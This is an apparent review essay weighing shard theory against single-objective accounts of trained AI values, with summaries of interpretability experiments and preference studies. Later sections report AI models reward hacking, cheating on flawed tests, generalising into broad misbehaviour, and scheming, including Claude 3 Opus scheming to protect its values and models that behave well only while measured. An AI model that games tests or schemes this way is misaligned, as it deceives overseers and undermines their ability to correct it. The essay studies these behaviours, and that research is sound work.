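Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the order of events matters too. If the agent first discovers the mistakes in its rewards, it might exploit them and come to value whatever they reward. If it first comes to endorse its desire for diamonds, it might avoid exploiting the mistakes, for the same reason that the people in Byrnes's example never try cocaine. Wentworth called the second order possible but expected an agent to learn to spot patterns in its rewards long before it could protect its values from training. Someone else expected the reverse, because an agent that keeps predicting its own behaviour learns about its shards anyway, and it would already know about addiction from human data.

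Turner's argument also depends on early shards keeping their lead. One reader questioned this, but was very uncertain. As networks get larger, each update becomes smaller, so the order of training may matter less. Gradient descent also strengthens every input that would have helped, not only those that belong to a successful shard, as in the earlier calculation with doors and red objects. But larger networks usually train on more data, which might cancel out the effect of smaller updates.

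Wentworth's more practical complaint was that the proposed training rewards the agent for approaching diamonds but never for making them, and that the agent might come to dislike diamonds that are far away. Turner agreed that trainers could add rewards for making diamonds but thought a general desire to acquire them would probably be enough. He likes the idea of building swarms of solar collectors around stars, for example, even though he has never been rewarded for building one.

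### What survives reflection

Soares doubted that a desire for diamonds would survive even if training produced one. He argued that trainers can only make the agent intelligent by giving it tasks that require thinking, and that rewards for those tasks will also give it goals about understanding the world or using memory efficiently. The agent will also have shards for glittering things and for being close to diamonds. When it begins to reflect on all of these, what it ends up wanting will depend heavily on how it settles the conflicts between them.

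Soares illustrates this with someone who couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one after another but might still be able to drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide they should care about people they can't see, or care less about the people they can. The stronger feeling doesn't always survive reflection either. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only faintly uneasy about it, yet keep the unease and lose the enjoyment.

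Turner replied that if the agent chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they lead to, it will also choose its future values that way. It will reject a utility function that produces no diamonds because adopting it would lead to fewer diamonds. He did not object to the agent also valuing things like understanding the world. As for the person who enjoys mocking rivals, a shard that strongly influences decisions in one situation will survive only if it is also active during reflection and avoids direct conflict with other powerful shards.

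This is a good reply if the diamond shard controls the agent when it starts to reflect, the premise Soares rejects. Turner's story gives little support for that premise. The power shard in the story is also active in most situations, and another commenter suggested that shards for seeking power or doing science would have an advantage because they are closely tied to the planning that reflection uses. By comparison, the desire for diamonds might end up like an urge to eat ice cream whenever one sees it, which a person can plan around without considering it one of their deepest values. Turner agreed that the outcome of reflection is sensitive in some ways and that the question needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

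The fifth thesis in Chan's summary of shard theory is that shards that pursue a goal strategically in all situations will gain control over those that merely react. A shard for being healthy might steer a person away from the candy store, so the candy shard is never active and never gets strengthened. In Chan's toy model, each shard has a score, and the agent follows a shard with probability proportional to *e* raised to that score. If the health and candy shards both start at 0, the agent follows each half of the time. If rewards raise the health shard to 3 and leave the candy shard at 0, the agent follows the candy shard about 5% of the time. If the health shard reaches 5, that falls to less than 1%. The model assumes that one score keeps rising while the other stays fixed. Chan agrees that agents should become more coherent over time but doesn't know whether shards would seize control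 or merge.

In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like AGI* (2023), Byrnes considers whether a trained desire would survive. He proposes finding the concept of human flourishing inside a brain-like AI and editing the AI to find thoughts involving it extremely appealing. He compares the result to someone who becomes obsessed with the moon after the coolest person they know praises it. That person would want to stop a villain from blowing up the moon, and would not be satisfied with fooling themselves into believing that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon. Byrnes agrees with Turner on this point.

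Byrnes is much less sure what happens next. To be competent, the AI also has to find useful habits, such as keeping a to-do list, appealing, and nothing in its code separates these from its final goals. It might reflect on the meaning of life and decide to pursue the habits at the expense of human flourishing. "It also might not. I dunno," Byrnes writes. He hopes flourishing will keep the advantage because a habit is less appealing than the goal it serves, and he only needs some of the AI's good feelings towards flourishing to survive. The AI's concept of flourishing could also break up as it learns more, and the plan gives people no control over what the AI would then care about. Turner lists a similar problem among his open questions. An AI that thinks it is a robot may discover that it is running on a server farm, and it is unclear what being near a diamond would then mean to it. In *My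 AGI safety research* (2025), Byrnes still counted the 2023 plan as an example of one of his two "sketchy" approaches to alignment.

### From shards to a rational agent

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, complained that shard theorists were so determined to reject the picture of agents as rational maximizers that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Ngo thinks simple heuristics combine into larger, increasingly goal-directed units. For example, ordinary concern for other people might develop into a utilitarian part of the mind that pursues total welfare. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo liked shard theory more than Ngo did but saw the same gap. The theory starts with rules like "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining what happens in between.

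Turner told Ngo that he wasn't ignoring the question and pointed to the diamond story, but said he had got stuck and burned out before getting past the introductory material. He agreed with Kokotajlo that there was a substantial gap. The gap weakens the diamond story in particular, because the handshake requires shards that can influence plans about the agent's own future values, and the theory says most shards begin as something much simpler.

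Wei Dai, a computer scientist who often writes about AI alignment, asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually become something like an expected utility maximizer. Turner thought that many would, given enough time and the ability to modify themselves. Someone who cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work may end up with fewer of both, and so has a reason to stop. But the agent would create the utility function for its own use, as a way to compare outcomes. It would reject a function if it could foresee that following it would mean filling half the universe with tiny dog-like squiggles and the other half with diamond-like ones.

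A more general argument for coherence appeals to so-called coherence theorems. Suppose you prefer onions to pineapple on your pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Starting with mushrooms, you could pay a cent to switch to pineapple, another to switch to onions, and a third to switch back to mushrooms. You would have the same pizza and three cents less. The theorems supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to losses like this, so sufficiently advanced agents will avoid them by becoming coherent.

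*There are no coherence theorems* denies that any theorem shows this. The pizza example shows that trading in circles is wasteful, but an agent can avoid that without ranking every pair of options. It could refuse any swap that leaves it with something worse than an option it has already given up. Defenders can still point to a looser trend, since humans are more coherent than mice and smarter systems may be more coherent still. That gives some reason to expect smarter systems to make fewer wasteful choices, but it doesn't show that they do so by pursuing one fixed objective.

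The essay *Is strong coherence anti natural* defines strong coherence as choosing actions that approximately maximize the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world, and argues that humans and animals don't work this way. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* grants that an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds could learn to stop wasting resources that would get it more of either, but says it could do so without applying one utility function in all contexts.

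Thane Ruthenis accepts that shards are a stage in an agent's development but expects that development to end in a "wrapper-mind", an agent whose abilities all serve one fixed objective. For example, a boy who has learned to work hard at school might have to study remotely from a tropical island, where his grandmother bakes cakes and he can put off recorded lectures indefinitely. His old study habits no longer help, but if he has worked out that he values hard work, he can anticipate new distractions and plan around them. Ruthenis thinks capable agents will work out the values behind all their shards, find what those values have in common and eventually combine them into a single goal. That goal may look very different from the values it came from, as when a kind person becomes a utilitarian and goes to extremes.

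A critic replied that the boy's decision to adopt hard work as a goal is itself a product of his shards. In the critic's view, no separate planner could take over from the shards, because planning consists of shards responding to one another's outputs. Coherence theorems wouldn't change this, since they concern what an agent decides, not how it decides. An agent also might not want to convert its values into a utility function. If you value time with your family, spending years writing down a complete ranking of possible worlds is a poor way to get it. An AI that needs a successor could copy itself and avoid the risk of getting the utility function wrong. Ruthenis answered that a strongly superintelligent AI would find the conversion trivial and would have no reason to avoid it if the result were more effective. Ruthenis's argument therefore depends on the planner being separate from the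 shards and on the conversion becoming easy and safe, but Ruthenis doesn't establish either.

*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* bases the argument on training instead. It accepts that the shard stage is real but argues that training keeps correcting an agent until it needs less and less correction, and that a sufficiently strong agent produced this way would explicitly represent one objective and pursue it. However, small updates might be unable to produce such an agent, just as evolution can't produce Turner's example of wolves with sniper rifles through small changes, even though they would be extremely fit.

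Dai doubted that shard-based AI would be safe even if it chose its own utility function. The AI might choose a bad one by mistake, or one that suits itself but not people. Competition might also force the AI to become more like a maximizer before it was ready, much as people find it hard to stop their own AI arms race.

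## What experiments on trained networks show

The two accounts imply different structures inside a trained network. If shard theory is right, a network should contain separate circuits for different goals, each active only in some situations, and researchers should be able to weaken one without much affecting the rest. If the network is a mesa-optimizer with one coherent objective, it should search over options and rank them by the same standard in every situation. A network could also fall between the two, for example by searching over options but ranking them by several standards.

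### Goals and plans in small agents

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied an agent from earlier work on goal misgeneralization by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. Turner proposed and supervised the study, so it was not a neutral test of shard theory. The agent, a network with 3.5 million parameters, was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

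The researchers ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese would be right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for path length, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

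A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of numbers that roughly maps onto the maze. The researchers looked at these channels and found eleven that track the cheese. When they replaced the values in these eleven with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 numbers often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. But the agent was harder to send to places far from its usual route to the corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other cheese circuits that the researchers didn't find.

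The best evidence for separate goals comes from adding vectors to the network's activations or subtracting them. The researchers calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the corner made it more likely to go there, and the two edits didn't interfere with each other when combined. However, adding the cheese vector didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it seek the corner less.

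An agent with one objective could also behave differently in different mazes. If it valued both the cheese and the corner but disliked long walks, it would choose between them by weighing the value of each against the length of the walk. The effect of straight-line distance is some evidence against this explanation, because the length of a walk depends on the path. But the study didn't test whether the network compares options.

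In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did look for such comparisons. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets and a bad push can make the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does.

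Simple classifiers, called probes, used the agent's activations for each square to predict the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than ones that saw only the board. Together, the predicted moves form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes drops a route that turns out to be blocked. The agent's plans improve if it has to stand still for five steps before acting.

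To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route and edited the activations to favour the long one. When they edited the network's last layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Edits of the same size based on untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

Training on reward can therefore produce internal search without anyone designing it, as Hubinger and colleagues expected in their 2019 paper on mesa-optimization. But search doesn't imply a single objective. Bush and colleagues read and edited the agent's plans, but not the standard it uses to rank them, and their evidence that it evaluates plans comes mainly from examples. Every Sokoban level also has the same goal, so the agent never had to choose between goals. The maze agent did have to choose,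 but nobody checked whether it was searching. A more informative experiment would train a planning agent on two cues that always appear together, then separate them and test whether the agent ranks plans for both by the same standard.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from a network's internals. Even if that is true, knowing that a particular edit redirects an agent is useful, whatever we call what changed.

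### Preferences in language models

The main evidence for coherence comes from language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred by answering only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked about each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a utility with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>², chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as well as possible:

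$$p = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here p is the probability that the model picks x over y, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, if the mean for x is 1 higher than the mean for y and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will pick x about 84% of the time. The better the formula fits, the more closely the model's answers follow a single ranking.

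The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples contained a cycle like the one with the pizza toppings, compared with 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models chose the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences are disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

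Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't hold up when models are free to express indifference. Mazeika and colleagues had answered a similar objection by arguing that an indifferent model may always pick "A", and that averaging over both orders of the options correctly turns this into a 50–50 preference. This works for a model with no preference, but not for one that leans slightly one way when forced to choose and would otherwise decline.

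For the dispute over shards, it matters more whether these preferences affect anything besides survey answers. *Do LLMs have desires*, a later study posted on LessWrong, tested this with seven models and four writing tasks: persuasive essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The researchers told each model that good work would bring about an outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three other language models then judged the writing.

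No model reliably wrote better on any task when the outcome was one it had said it preferred. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't help. Telling the models to try harder did help, so they had room to improve. They did worse when the outcome was something like funding bioweapons aimed at ethnic groups, so they were paying attention to the outcomes. The models may have realized that the stakes weren't real, although their written reasoning rarely suggested this.

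A model can therefore rank outcomes consistently in a survey without working harder for the ones it ranks highest. Under shard theory, this could be because the influences behind the survey answers are mostly inactive during other tasks. But the result would be the same if the answers didn't express values at all.

### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI fails by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They had models attempt each task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

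$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer and 1 for a model whose mistakes scatter evenly around the right answer.

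The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions. Wherever they could measure both the consistent and the scattered parts of the error, errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question also had more scattered errors than shorter ones, though the two were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy.

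In an experiment closer to mesa-optimization, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target faster than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are likely to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal.

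In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objected that in most of the experiments, errors did not become more scattered as models got larger. He added that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent but could still pursue a dangerous goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the hot mess paper's authors, replied that such a model would be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. He also argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it consistently produces an outcome that people don't want. But RobertM noted that a scheming model may behave well as long as anyone is measuring it.

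Hägele and colleagues conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across attempts, and that they had overstated some of the implications for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of longer reasoning, based on the questions rather than the models. On many questions, a short argument may justify only a few of the answers, while a long one can justify more.

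Even if the results are right, they are weak evidence about how many objectives a model has. The researchers repeated the same task, so a model whose values vary by situation could still behave consistently across the repeats. A model with a single objective could also make scattered errors because it is bad at pursuing that objective.

### How far the effects of training spread

Researchers can also look for a single objective by training a model in one kind of situation and seeing what changes in others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training language models to write insecure code also made them behave harmfully in many unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The models still behaved normally much of the time. In later experiments, learning to reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, also led models to misbehave more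 broadly. The broader misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers presented reward hacking as acceptable during training, even though the models still learned to do it.

The spread therefore depends on more than which actions training strengthens. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that language models learn to play many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a model trained to write insecure code may be learning to play someone malicious, whereas a model given permission to exploit a test isn't. This differs from both other accounts because the model's values would come mostly from a character it already knew how to play rather than from the rewards themselves.

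Good behaviour can also spread to situations unlike those in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models then almost completely stopped misbehaving in a test that placed the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on examples similar to the test also raised test scores, but it didn't improve the models' behaviour in separate audits. However, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often carries over badly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

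If a model had one objective and training changed it, the change should affect its behaviour nearly everywhere. The narrow effects that Lindsey describes are therefore evidence that current models don't work this way, or at least that alignment training doesn't change the objective. A shard can be active in few situations or in many, so shard theory is compatible with both narrow and broad effects. Neither result supports it much, then, unless someone predicts in advance how far a particular change will spread.

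### What training reinforces

Turner does claim one successful prediction. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each had several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to cheat by writing code specifically for the wrong case. When the researchers told it to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, it cheated 28% of the time. They kept 146 solutions, all honest, and trained the model on them without the instruction to cheat.

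On new problems of the same kind, the model then cheated more often than before, probably because the honest solutions came with written reasoning, half of which mentioned the tests and 32% of which stated an intention to pass them. When the researchers left the instruction in during training, the model cheated less. The same data also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot, cheated less afterwards, but still more than they did after training with the instruction left in.

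Turner, who suggested the idea and mentored the project, called the result a win for the view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. He argued that few people before 2022 had thought that what an AI learns depends on why it took an action. Oliver Daniels replied that people had already discussed this at length, since goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment are both about agents that get high reward for the wrong reasons. He thought shard theory's contribution was its emphasis on the order of training and on messy heuristics. Another participant answered that those older worries concern agents that pursue a wrong goal because it earns reward, whereas thinking about cheating did nothing to help produce these honest solutions.

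A different commenter noted that the experiment shows that training on a line of written reasoning makes a model reason that way more often, but not that training strengthens the hidden computation that originally produced an answer. An update could make the same words more likely without strengthening that computation. The researchers also trained the model to copy text, including the reasoning, and used no reward signal. Nobody had tried training on the code alone, which would show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

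*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) sets out a more general way to predict what training favours. It asks how far the behaviour that a motivation produces would help that motivation keep its influence on the AI. Three kinds of AI do well by this measure:

- Fitness-seekers want to be selected, or want something that directly leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers want something that they can get only if they are selected, such as long-term power.
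- Kludges have a mixture of motivations that together earn high reward, each of which may matter only in some situations.

Some trained models have a mix of motives that vary with context, which is close to what shard theory describes. Anthropic researchers produced a model that cares about reward hacking when it writes code but behaves well in chats. Scheming doesn't require a single goal, since Claude 3 Opus has schemed to protect animal welfare in some situations and its own harmlessness in others.

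The essay's main argument against kludges is that an AI with a separate motivation for each familiar training task has none for a new one, though it may still know what would earn reward there. Training on the new task will then strengthen more general motivations, such as wanting reward. However, developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one motivation for each would be enough. The essay also suggests telling some of these AIs apart by making them a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept even if this led developers to train the tendency away, while an AI that wanted to keep its influence would refuse. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection changes an AI's motivations.

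### Whether current systems are evidence about future ones

Thane Ruthenis doubts that any of this evidence can settle the dispute. In an exchange with Turner when GPT-4 was among the best models, Ruthenis argued that no amount of data about the insides of language models would show which account is right about a generally intelligent AI. Researchers would need either such an AI to study or a formal theory of how it thinks. Until then, Ruthenis said, both sides have about equally good evidence, because both generalize from humans or language models and rely on theories that nobody has made rigorous. Ruthenis concluded that developers shouldn't build larger systems until they can prove them safe.

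Turner replied that an analogy is only as good as the mechanism the two cases share. In shard theory, that mechanism is the way both brains and neural networks learn. He asked what shared mechanism supported the claim that smart systems will pursue goals consistently across situations. He expected dangerous agents eventually, and put the chance of a huge catastrophe at 5–15%. But he thought these agents would come from programs people build around language models, not from deception hidden inside the network, and that the two dangers require different precautions.

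Sohl-Dickstein gives another reason to rely on current systems. Trends in how error falls with scale have often held from toy networks to highly capable models, so he trusts such trends more than thought experiments.

These replies are persuasive for AI that developers train much as they do today, and models have become far more capable since Ruthenis raised the objection. They are less persuasive for an AI that examines and rewrites its own values. Ruthenis expects that process to produce a single objective, and none of these experiments let a network do this.
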